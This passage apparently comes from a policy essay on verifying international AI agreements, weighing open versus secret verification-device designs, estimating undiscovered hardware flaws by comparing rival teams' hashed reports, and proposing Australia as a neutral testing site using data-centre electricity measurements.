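Rivals can trust a device more easily if they can read its design. An article in Lawfare makes this argument about code, which every party can inspect in full to confirm that it keeps only the information the job requires. A human inspector's memory can't be checked this way. Publishing the design also lets people outside both governments look for flaws, which helps because so few people work in the field.

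The case for secrecy is strongest for methods of attack. An agency that knows how to read a key out of a chip may use the same technique to spy on other targets, and publishing the technique would end that use. Once an agreement depends on a device, publishing an unfixed flaw in it also shows violators how to cheat. Some details must stay secret for the checks to work, such as the keys and the choice of which jobs to re-run.

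A good verification tool should still work when the prover knows its full design. A state will probably obtain the design anyway, through its engineers or its spies, so a device that depends on a secret design protects the verifier only until then. Openness is also least disruptive early on. If researchers publish a flaw in a prototype today, they don't undermine any agreement, because none relies on the prototype. Discovering the same flaw after installation could force two governments to choose between hiding it and suspending the checks.

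Attack results are harder to share between rivals, because each side may be tempted to report some flaws and save others for later use. But comparing two teams' reports can show roughly how many flaws are missing from both. Suppose an American team finds 12 flaws in a prototype and a Chinese team finds 10, with six on both lists. Together they have found 16, and the Chinese team has found half of the flaws on the American list. If the teams worked independently, the Chinese team probably found about half of all the flaws. That would mean there are about 20 in total, including about four that neither team has found.

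A dishonest team could distort this estimate if it saw the other list first. The Chinese team could hide the four flaws that the Americans had missed and report only the six that both teams had found. The estimated total would then be 12, and the device would appear to have no flaws left to find. To prevent this, the teams could exchange hashes of their lists before revealing them. A team that wanted to hide flaws would then have to choose which ones without knowing what the other had found. If the Chinese team reported only five of its ten flaws, and three of those were on the American list, the estimate would still be 20. The two lists would contain 14 different flaws, so both sides would know that about six were missing.

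This method probably underestimates the number of flaws, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the subtle ones. A team could also hide only its subtlest discoveries, which the other team is least likely to have made. It would be unwise to declare a device safe based on the estimate, but a high estimate would be a good reason to delay manufacture.

### Help from countries without leading AI companies

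Other countries could do some of the testing. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia would make a credible verifier because it has no frontier AI companies to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 facilities of the network that monitors nuclear tests, and one of its government offices has long experience checking nuclear and chemical commitments. The article admits that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia might therefore be more useful for testing equipment than for judging who has cheated.

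Australia's 160 data centres could provide realistic conditions for such tests. Early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help to distinguish training from other computing, and a Lowy Institute article proposes testing this at scale in working facilities. Australia's AI Safety Institute has only A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification, so the article calls for a separate research programme, open to universities, startups and data centre operators. Companies are developing another 90 data centres, and the government could support those that volunteer to install measuring equipment during construction, when the cables are still easy to reach and no customer has to go offline.
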